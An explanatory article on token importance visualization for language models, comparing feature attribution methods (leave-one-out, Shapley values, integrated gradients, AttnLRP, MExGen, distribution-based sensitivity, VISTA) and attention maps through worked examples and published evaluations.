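# Token importance visualization for large language models: how attribution, attention, counterfactual and knowledge-graph tools compare

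## What a token importance display shows

A token importance display shows which parts of a prompt a language model's output depended on. The most common form is coloured text, with darker shading on the words that a scoring method rates as more influential. Other displays are attention maps, lists of edited prompts with the output each one produces, or graphs of related facts. The basic unit is the token, a word or piece of a word, because language models read and write text in tokens.

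Developers use these displays to debug prompts, and auditors use them to look for models that get good results for bad reasons. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite film-review classifiers that largely ignored the review whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Part of the demand for explanations is also legal, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, trace it to the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection law. Readers of machine-written answers often want to check the source. When a model answers from documents fetched by a search system, they cannot tell which passage the answer came from, or whether the model ignored the documents and relied on its training.

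### From prompt to output

A language model works one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

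At each step the network first computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

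The words a model has already written become part of its input, so the fifth word of an answer may depend more on the fourth than on anything in the prompt. Random sampling also lets one prompt lead to many different answers. "The output" can therefore mean a single token, a whole answer, or the distribution of answers the model would give over many runs. The quantity a display explains is called its target.

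Users of earlier tools hardly had to choose a target, the output to be explained. Those tools were developed around classifiers built on BERT, a Google model that reads a text in both directions at once. A sentiment classifier assigns a film review one of two labels, so the natural target was the score of the predicted label. GPT-type models generate text from left to right, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 they became the models that most people wanted to understand. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by this difference in architecture, since a method that suits one type may not transfer to the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still lists "What is the prediction?" and "What is the feature?" among the open difficulties for large language models. Its literature search ended in April 2025,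 and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) cites newer methods for outputs of many tokens, but users of those methods still have to choose a target.

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows why the choice matters. A developer is building a feature that recommends restaurant dishes. The prompt contains three worked examples, each with a customer's tastes, a dish, a short analysis and a recommendation. It ends with a new customer, who likes cheese and cannot eat eggs, and a new dish, Quiche Lorraine. The model writes the analysis, "A savoury tart with cheese and eggs", and then the recommendation, "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

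If the developer picks the single token "worth" as the target, the question is why "worth" was likely to come next, given everything up to "but it's". Much of the credit may go to those last few words, and the display may show little about eggs. If the target is the full recommendation sentence, the question is what led the model to recommend the dish, and the analysis the model has just written counts as input. The developer in the published example chose this target. The darkest shading fell on the analysis line of an earlier example in the prompt, about onion soup for a customer who dislikes onions. The recommendation right after that line read "You have to try it", evidently a copy-and-paste mistake, which the developer then corrected. If the target is the whole answer, the display also has to account for the description of the tart, which the name of the dish largely explains. A developer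 who cares about safety might want a different target, such as how often the model would recommend the quiche in a hundred runs.

Most scoring methods need a single number to explain, so a tool has to boil a whole answer down to one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call the function that does this a scalarizer. Where the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log probability of the original answer:

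S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, possibly with parts removed, y is the original answer and ℓ is its length in tokens. The tool holds the answer fixed, alters the prompt, and measures how probable the original answer remains. When ℓ = 1, the formula reduces to the classifier case. Averaging over tokens can understate the importance of a phrase that affects only one decisive token. Suppose deleting a phrase lowers the log probability of one such token in a ten-token answer by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged. The score drops by 0.3. Another phrase that only sets the tone, but whose deletion lowers the log probability of every token by 0.5, would look more important. Some commercial services return text without probabilities. For those, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the answer to the altered prompt with the original answer by similarity of wording or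 meaning.

Attribution is often clearer when it compares two candidate tokens. Ferrando and colleagues point out that many tokens with nearly the same meaning compete for the same place in a sentence, so attribution scores for a single predicted token mix grammar with content. Contrastive attribution instead explains the difference between two tokens' logits, such as those of "worth" and "unsuitable", so anything that supports both equally cancels out.

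### Four families and their questions

**Feature attribution** gives each token an attribution score, a number that estimates how much the token contributed to the target. Some methods delete or mask tokens and measure how the target changes, while others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the target is to small changes in the input.

**Attention displays** are used to examine where in the text the model drew information from. They show the weights that attention heads, components of a transformer network, give to earlier positions. *XAI meets LLMs*, a survey by Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2024), describes BertViz, a tool that shows these patterns at several scales, from single neurons to whole layers.

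**Counterfactual tools** test which changes to the prompt would alter the output. One of them, Polyjuice, uses a fine-tuned GPT-2 to write realistic variants of a sentence and gives users some control over the type and location of the edit.

**Knowledge-graph tools** are meant to show which facts or associations are involved. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations. Cambria and colleagues cite work that extracted such graphs from BERT-type models at different stages of training. They also cite LMExplainer, a system that combines a knowledge graph with a second neural network to explain a model's predictions.

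In the quiche example, an attribution tool would assign a score to "Can't eat eggs". An attention map would show how much weight various heads gave that line while the model was writing the recommendation. A counterfactual tool would change "eggs" to "nuts", run the model again and compare the answers. A knowledge-graph tool might display a link showing that Quiche Lorraine contains eggs. These results can differ without any of them being wrong. For instance, the link between quiche and eggs is true of the dish whether or not the model used it.

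### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers had often conflated the two.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical system that shades random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the shaded words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task. But the heat maps don't show what influenced the model, because the shaded tokens were chosen at random. An explanation can thus be persuasive and even useful without being at all faithful. Sun therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as a third quality that needs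 its own tests.

The difference matters in practice to someone checking sources. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that receives two passages containing different answers. The model takes "Cleveland" from the second passage, but one of the two explanations highlights "Philadelphia" in the first. Anyone who relied on that explanation would check the wrong passage.

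*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that a model may solve a problem by a method no human would use, and a faithful account of that method could look like nonsense. A strange heat map is therefore weak evidence against the method that produced it. Researchers can't compare the heat map directly with the model's true reasoning, so they rely on indirect tests, which rest on their own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a large network will be strictly faithful, because any simplification loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

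### Choices the reader does not see

In one example from Bastings and colleagues, four standard methods scored the tokens in the same sentence for the same BERT classifier. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. Sarpong and Commey argue that much disagreement of this kind comes from settings that users rarely see, and that every feature attribution method relies on assumptions. Five settings matter for almost any coloured-text display: the target, the unit of text, the baseline, the aggregation and the colour scale.

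Bastings and colleagues measured the effect of several of them. They planted an artificial token in some reviews so that the token alone determined the label, and trained BERT on a mixture of these and the original reviews. On test examples containing the token, this classifier scored close to 100%, while one trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the first classifier must have been relying on the token. A good method should rank that token first.

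Even for one token, a tool can explain either the logit or the probability, and this choice of target can change which words appear important. Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and deleting a word lowers all three by 1. The first token's logit halves, but its probability stays at 0.67 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The deleted word therefore looks important if the tool explains the logit but irrelevant if it explains the probability. Bastings and colleagues tested integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. On long film reviews, one version of it ranked the planted token first in 99% of cases when it explained logits and in 80% when it explained probabilities.

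**Unit of text.** Tools can score tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Sarpong and Commey warn that scores for different units are not comparable unless the tool's makers state how they grouped the text. Tenney and colleagues let users switch between units because a long prompt is hard to read with a score on every word fragment.

To measure what a token contributed, a method compares it with a **baseline** that represents its absence, such as a mask token, a padding token or a vector of zeros. In the integrated gradients tests, the choice of baseline changed the results more than anything else. The figures below are the share of cases in which the method ranked the planted token first when explaining logits.

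| Baseline | Long film reviews | Short sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 99% | 71% |
| Vector of zeros | 59% | 29% |
| Padding token | 28% | 79% |

The worst baseline for long reviews was the best for short sentences, so a default setting chosen using one kind of text may fail on another. All these figures come from a classifier, and the ranking of settings could well differ for a generative model.

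**Aggregation.** A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a gradient method yields one value for each number. The tool must then combine these values into a single score. When Bastings and colleagues used the length of the gradient vector as the score, a planted token ranked first in 99% of short sentences. When they used the average, in which positive and negative values can cancel, it ranked first in 41%. Some tools also combine token scores into a sentence score. Tenney and colleagues add them up, which they acknowledge can make long segments look more important, though they saw little trouble from this in informal trials.

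**Colour scale.** The last step turns numbers into shades. A tool may drop the minus signs, cut off extreme values, or stretch the scale so that the highest score always gets the darkest colour. With a stretched scale, every prompt appears to have an important word, even if no word made much difference. Readers can also misjudge the shading. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers sentences with random shading and asked how important a given word had been to the model. The crowdworkers rated short words lower, even though the shading showed the importance directly. Bar charts removed this effect. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports the same effect with longer Wikipedia texts, both for random shading and for scores from a real attribution method.

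## How feature attribution tools score tokens

Feature attribution methods can give very different scores for the same model and prompt, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose the target is the logit of "unsuitable" in a dish recommendation, and three statements in the prompt affect it. Statements a and b both say, in different words, that the customer cannot eat eggs. Statement c says that the customer dislikes cream. Each has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the logit is

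f(a, b, c) = 4(a + b − ab) + c

One warning about eggs raises the logit by 4, and a second adds nothing because the term −ab cancels its effect. Statement c adds 1. The logit is 5 when all three statements are present and 0 at the baseline, where all three are absent.

### Leave-one-out ablation

The simplest method removes one token at a time. A tool runs the model on the full prompt x, removes token i, runs the model again and records the change:

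score(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

Removing a gives f(0, 1, 1) = 4(0 + 1 − 0) + 1 = 5. The logit is unchanged, so a scores 0, and b scores 0 for the same reason. Removing c lowers the logit to 4, so c scores 1. The scores for (a, b, c) are therefore (0, 0, 1).

Statements a and b are redundant, since either is enough on its own. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, although together they supply four fifths of the logit, so a reader of the display would think that only cream mattered. Real prompts often contain this kind of repetition, such as when two retrieved documents state the same fact. The zeros are still correct, but only as measures of what would happen if a single statement were removed. A developer who wanted a shorter prompt could safely delete a, but the scores would then be out of date, because b would now score 4.

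Tokens that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as an example. Setting any one factor to zero makes the product zero, so each factor scores 24 and the scores add up to 72.

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs for a prompt of n tokens. You et al. call this prohibitive for modern networks but still use it as their reference for judging faster methods. Its scores depend only on a network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores.

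### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. Here the tokens are the players and the target is the winnings. The method starts from the baseline, adds the tokens one by one in some order, and credits each with the change it causes in the target. A token's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

In half of the orders, a comes before b and raises the logit by 4. In the other half, b has already raised it, and a adds nothing. The average is therefore 2 for both a and b. Statement c adds 1 in every order. The scores (2, 2, 1) add up to the full logit of 5.

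The usual formula groups the orders by which tokens came before token i. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, gives it as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other tokens, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies the method to models that read both images and text, lists four properties that only Shapley values have together:

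- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the target's change from the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** tokens with interchangeable effects get equal scores.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
- **Dummy:** a token that never changes anything scores zero.

Guaranteeing these properties takes a lot of computation. *TokenShapley* (2025) explains that an exact calculation needs the value of every subset of tokens. A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10⁶⁰ for 200 tokens. The paper also points to a fast exact method for nearest-neighbour models, which predict by looking up similar stored examples, but language models have no equivalent method.

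Tools therefore estimate the scores by sampling token orders. One random order might give three tokens scores of (4, 0, 1) and the next (0, 4, 1), and the average settles near (2, 2, 1). Each order takes about one model run per token, so 100 orders of a 200-token prompt take about 20,000 runs. KernelSHAP samples subsets of tokens instead and fits a weighted linear regression in which each token's coefficient is its score. It concentrates on very small and very large subsets, where a single token's effect is easiest to see. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the scores, so most of the computation happens during training and scoring a new input takes little more.

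Even with sampling, many of the subsets are fragments of text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's outputs on them may have little to do with how it processes the full prompt.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradients measure the effect of small changes, but a token cannot change slightly. Gradient methods therefore work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. One forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all the tokens.

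Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to turn a token's gradient into a single score:

gradient norm: score(i) = ‖∇ᵢf‖

gradient × input: score(i) = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

Here ∇ᵢf is the gradient for token i and xᵢ is its embedding. The norm is the length of the gradient, so it is never negative and shows only how sensitive the target is to the token. Gradient × input can be negative, so it can show that a token lowered the target.

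In the example, the gradients are 4(1 − b) for a, 4(1 − a) for b, and 1 for c. When all three inputs are present, each equals 1, so the gradients are (0, 0, 1), and multiplying them by the inputs doesn't change them. Both egg warnings score zero, as they do with leave-one-out, because a small change to one has no effect while the other is fully present.

A gradient can be zero even when a single input determines the output, a problem known as saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

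Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, a, b and c all equal α along this line, so the gradient for a is 4(1 − α). It falls steadily from 4 to 0 and averages 2. The resulting scores are (2, 2, 1), the same as the Shapley values.

The scores from integrated gradients also add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Tools can use this to check the calculation, since they replace the integral with an average over typically 20 to 300 points. With only two points, at α = 0.5 and α = 1, the example would give (1, 1, 1), which adds up to 3 instead of 5, a sign that the calculation needs more points.

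Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

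They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies.

When integrated gradients is applied to text, the points between a baseline embedding and a real one usually match no word, so much of the score comes from inputs the model would never receive. Bau Lab's notes describe a variant, uniform discretized integrated gradients, that follows a curved path closer to the embeddings of actual words.

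### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target's value and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each step it divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it. Ideally, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

For the weighted sums that make up much of a network, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

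Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

Here xᵢwᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, zⱼ is unit j's total, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive relevance scores of 6 and 2.

Transformers also contain operations that this rule does not cover. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for them:

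- **Functions of one number:** the single input receives all the relevance.
- **Products:** each factor receives half. Attention layers need this rule because they multiply attention weights by value vectors, which carry the content that passes between tokens.
- **Softmax:** a linear approximation divides the relevance, and a constant term absorbs part of it. Softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues argue that the inputs should not get all the credit.

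The whole calculation takes about as much compute as one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an implementation that computes gradient × input with altered gradient rules at certain layers. The same pass also scores neurons. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find neurons that mattered when a model completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". By switching one of these neurons off and others on, they changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

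A weakness of AttnLRP is that its scores can depend on how the network computes a function, as the running example shows. If the network computes f as 4a + 4b − 4ab + c, the four terms contribute 4, 4, −4 and 1. The product rule splits the −4 equally between a and b, so the scores are (2, 2, 1). If the network computes the same function as 4 − 4(1 − a)(1 − b) + c, both factors in the product are zero, so no relevance reaches a or b. The constant receives 4, and the scores are (0, 0, 1).

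You et al. prove that the product rule can give different scores when the same multiplication is grouped differently. For (2 × 3) × 4, it assigns 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12, but for 2 × (3 × 4) it assigns them 12, 6 and 6. They also built two small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks had identical weights and outputs but multiplied the same matrices in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores were identical.

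They also compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants and sends no relevance through the softmax. On short film-review sentences, with a BERT classifier, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 and AttnLRP's was 0.22. On long reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation close to zero on both. These figures are weak evidence about which method is more faithful, because leave-one-out misses redundant words, so a method that correctly credited both egg warnings would agree with it less.

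*Revisiting LRP* also objects that earlier versions of LRP for transformers assign no relevance to positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position. These versions therefore lose part of the total relevance, along with any influence from word order.

The table compares the compute each method needs and its results on the running example. A "pass" here is one forward run of the model followed by one backward run.

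| Method | Access needed | Cost for n tokens | Cost for 200 tokens | Scores for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | n + 1 runs | 201 runs | (0, 0, 1) |
| Shapley, exact | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs | about 10⁶⁰ runs | (2, 2, 1) |
| Shapley, 100 sampled orders | Outputs | about 100n runs | about 20,000 runs | near (2, 2, 1) |
| Gradient, gradient × input | Weights | 1 pass | 1 pass | (0, 0, 1) |
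| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 passes | 20 to 300 passes | (2, 2, 1) |
| AttnLRP | Weights | about 1 pass | about 1 pass | (2, 2, 1) or (0, 0, 1) |

### Scoring a generated answer

When a tool explains a whole answer, the basic result is a grid with one score for each pair of input and output tokens. A 200-token prompt and a 50-token answer produce 10,000 scores, plus 1,225 more for the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones. If the tool holds the answer fixed, one run gives the probability of every answer token, so leave-one-out still takes 201 runs. Gradient methods require a separate backward pass for each answer token, unless the tool first combines the tokens into one target.

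MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, leaves fewer scores to read by giving each part of the prompt one score for the whole answer. Their example of the text-only case, which measures similarity to the original answer, uses a short passage about Beyoncé and asks where she was born. If an altered version of the passage still says "Born and raised in Houston", the model repeats its original answer, for a similarity score of 1.0. If the passage says only "Born in Houston", the answer loses "and raised" and scores 0.4. If the passage doesn't mention Houston, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01.

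Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested five measures of text similarity, including embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, and a model that judges whether one text implies another. For a summarisation model, rankings from these measures correlated at 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on the model's own probabilities. The researchers recommend using probabilities where possible. This may require probabilities for the entire vocabulary, because removing a passage can make the original answer very unlikely. Some services list only the few most likely tokens.

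To reduce the number of model runs, MExGen starts with large units and splits only the most important ones. For a document of 20 sentences with 25 words each, word-by-word ablation takes 501 runs, while scoring the sentences takes 21. If the tool then splits the top two sentences into words, scoring the other 18 sentences and the 50 words takes 68 more runs, for a total of 89.

This shortcut can fail when the text repeats itself. If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a low score, and the tool may never split them. MExGen also offers two methods that sometimes remove several units together. C-LIME fits a linear model to the results of a limited number of removals, usually five or ten times the number of units. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values but removes only units near the one it is scoring. If the two sentences are far apart, L-SHAP never removes both at once,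 so neither score reflects the shared fact.

In the automated evaluation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked text first and measured how much the output changed. They tested eight combinations of model and dataset, and the main competitor was PartitionSHAP, a Shapley method for long texts. All three MExGen methods beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations. The gap was widest when Llama-3 answered questions about short passages, where L-SHAP scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. Leave-one-out scored 54.9 on that task and was close behind the other MExGen methods throughout, so the more elaborate methods added little on this test.

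They also asked models to rank the parts of a text by their importance to the model's own summary. On one set of news articles, Granite-3.3's own ranking scored 9.5, against about 19 for MExGen using probabilities. On another set, the larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer, scoring 13.5 against 14.1 for MExGen's best method. Both models are now old, so it is unclear how well current models would do.

The human evaluation produced different results from the automated test. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine learning practitioners pairs of explanations for news summaries and asked which better explained how the model had produced the summary. Participants chose explanations with scores based on text similarity 57% of the time and those with scores based on the model's probabilities 35% of the time. They also favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP, although the two had performed about equally in the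 automated test. Participants could not see what the model had used, so their answers measure plausibility, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that perceived fidelity may differ from actual fidelity.

### When answers vary from run to run

MExGen explains one particular answer, but if the model samples its output randomly, the answer could change by chance after an edit to the prompt. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares ways of computing Shapley values under random sampling. Storing one answer for each subset of the prompt and reusing it preserves the scores' mathematical guarantees but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Sampling several answers for each subset and averaging their values makes the scores more stable but takes more computation.

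Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, take the whole distribution of answers as the target. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, is for models that users can reach only through an interface. It needs no weights or probabilities, only the ability to request many answers. It works as follows:

1. Request 40 answers to the original prompt.
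2. Replace one word with a close neighbour. Rauba and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest synonyms; for "defendant" the neighbours were "accused", "respondent" and "litigant".
3. Request 40 answers to the changed prompt.
4. Turn every answer into an embedding.
5. Measure how far apart the two groups of embeddings are.
6. Repeat for the other neighbours and the other words, and average the results for each word.

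The effect size is the energy distance between the two groups, which compares distances across the groups with distances inside them:

E = 2 × mean d(Y, Y′) − mean d(Y, Y) − mean d(Y′, Y′)

Y is the set of original answers, Y′ is the set of new ones, and d is the distance between two embeddings. The paper's main text uses a similarity instead of d, which reverses the sign, but its published code uses a distance. Suppose a model always approves a loan, and after the swap it approves only half the time. Let the distance be 0 between matching answers and 1 between an approval and a refusal. The average distance is then 0.5 between original and new answers, 0 among the original answers and 0.5 among the new ones, so E = 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With similarities, the result would be −0.5.

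A p-value shows whether chance could explain the difference. The tool randomly splits the 80 answers into two groups of 40 and recomputes E, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an E at least as large as the real one.

This test addresses a weakness of methods that compare single answers, but its scores can mislead. A decisive word could get a low score if its replacement is a close synonym. Replacing "eggs" with "omelettes", for example, hardly changes what the customer can eat. Swapping one word at a time also misses redundancy, as leave-one-out does. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the answers divided by the size of the edit, but their algorithm leaves out the division, so a word without close synonyms may look more important than it is.

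The statistics can also miss real effects. With the cosine distance that Rauba and colleagues chose, E equals the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings, after scaling every embedding to length 1, so it cannot detect a change that leaves the average the same. Averaging p-values can hide an effect too. If two neighbours of a word give p-values of 0.6 and the third gives 0, the average is 0.4 and the word looks unimportant, even though one swap clearly changed the answers.

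Rauba and colleagues present the method as an exploratory aid and illustrate it with legal and medical prompts. In the medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, and they interpret this as a sign of stability. Word rankings correlated weakly across the seven models they compared, at 0.14 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and 0.44 for the most similar pair. They attribute this to differences between the models, though sampling noise would also lower the correlations.

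The main drawback is the number of answers the model must generate. A prompt of 200 different words, with three neighbours per word and 40 answers per prompt, needs 24,040 answers even if the tool reuses the 40 from the original prompt. Leave-one-out needs 201 runs for the same prompt and generates no new text when probabilities are available.

### VISTA: scores without a model run

Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, avoid this cost by never querying the language model. Their tool looks up each word in GloVe, a fixed table that represents words as lists of numbers, here 50 per word. It adds these word vectors into a single vector E for the whole prompt. To score a word with vector v, it subtracts v from E and measures what changes:

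angular score = (1 − cos θ) / 2

magnitude score = | |E| − |E − v| | / |E|

Here θ is the angle between E and E − v, and |E| is the length of E. A third score compares v with E number by number and gives extra weight where their signs differ. The word's importance is the product of the three scores.

VISTA calculates its scores without using any model's predictions, so its maps cannot show "token-level contributions to model predictions", although the paper's abstract says they do. A prompt gets the same scores whichever model processes it and whatever the model answers. Word order doesn't affect the scores either, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical scores. At most, the maps show which words stand out in the prompt according to GloVe.

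The paper's worked example also contradicts its own formulas, because no set of word vectors could produce the scores it lists for the seven words of "The AI system processes natural language effectively". Five of the words have angular scores above 0.5: "AI" (0.89), "processes" (0.82), "language" (0.71), "system" (0.67) and "effectively" (0.52). A score above 0.5 means that cos θ is negative, so E · (E − v) is negative and E · v is greater than |E|². The products E · v for these five words therefore add up to more than 5|E|², and the scores of the other two words imply that their products are also positive. But E is the sum of the seven word vectors, so all seven products must add up to exactly |E|².

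Ahmed and colleagues later add a generalised additive model, a statistical model that sums one smooth curve for each input. The inputs are the three scores and the word's position in the prompt. The model learns to predict the percentile rank that VISTA's original formula gives each word. The scores now depend on word position, but VISTA still uses no output from a language model.

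## What attention maps measure

Unlike VISTA's scores, attention weights come from the language model, which computes them every time it runs. A tool with access to the model's internals can therefore display them with almost no extra computation. An attention weight measures how much one position in the text draws on another inside one component of the network. It does not measure how much the answer depended on a word, and the two can differ greatly.

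### Queries, keys and values

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token and updates it layer by layer. Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from every hidden state. The queries and keys determine how much information each position takes from the others, and the values contain that information.

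To update position i, a head compares its query with the key of each position j:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are never negative and add up to 1. In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

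The layer multiplies each head's output by a learned matrix and sums the results. Multiplying the value vectors by that matrix before summing them gives the same output, so the output is also a weighted sum of these "projected" value vectors.

An attention map shows the weights α but not the values. It also shows attention to positions, which don't correspond exactly to words. After the first layer, the hidden state at "eggs" may contain information from every earlier word in the prompt, so a later head that attends to that position may be picking up information from those words rather than from "eggs".

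### BertViz, exBERT and AttentionViz

BertViz displays attention in three ways, which *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) demonstrates on GPT-2 and BERT. The attention-head view prints the text in two columns and joins the tokens with lines, which are heavier for larger weights and coloured by head. The model view puts all layers and heads on one screen, and the neuron view shows how individual numbers in the vectors affect the attention scores. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) gives an example of a GPT-2 head that attends mainly to the previous token, so its map shows how the head behaves but reveals little about which words matter.

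*exBERT* (2019) describes a tool that displays hidden states alongside attention. Users supply their own collection of texts, and the tool checks whether the hidden states capture properties such as grammatical features or position. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes a tool for finding patterns across many inputs. It plots each head's queries and keys together as points in a single plot, and arranges the plots in a grid with one row per layer.

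The models in the AttentionViz paper have 12 layers of 12 heads, so each grid contains 144 plots. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads and produces 1,024 attention maps for every prompt. With a 200-token prompt, each map contains 20,100 weights, or more than 20 million in total. Users must either pick a few heads or average them all. If they pick, they can easily find a head that happens to match what they expected. Averaging gives equal influence to a head that tracks the previous token and one that retrieves the answer.

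### The dispute of 2019

Researchers were debating whether attention explains predictions before GPT-type models became the main concern. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied smaller networks in which a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, produced hidden states and a single attention layer combined them into a prediction. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

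Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to compare attention's ranking of words with the rankings from gradients and leave-one-out. τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On long film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, all the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the BiLSTM lowered the agreement because it mixes information from the whole text into each hidden state, while an attention map assigns that state's weight only to the word at its position. Transformers mix information in every layer, so the same objection applies to them.

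In other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely affected the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. For patients with the diagnosis, changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

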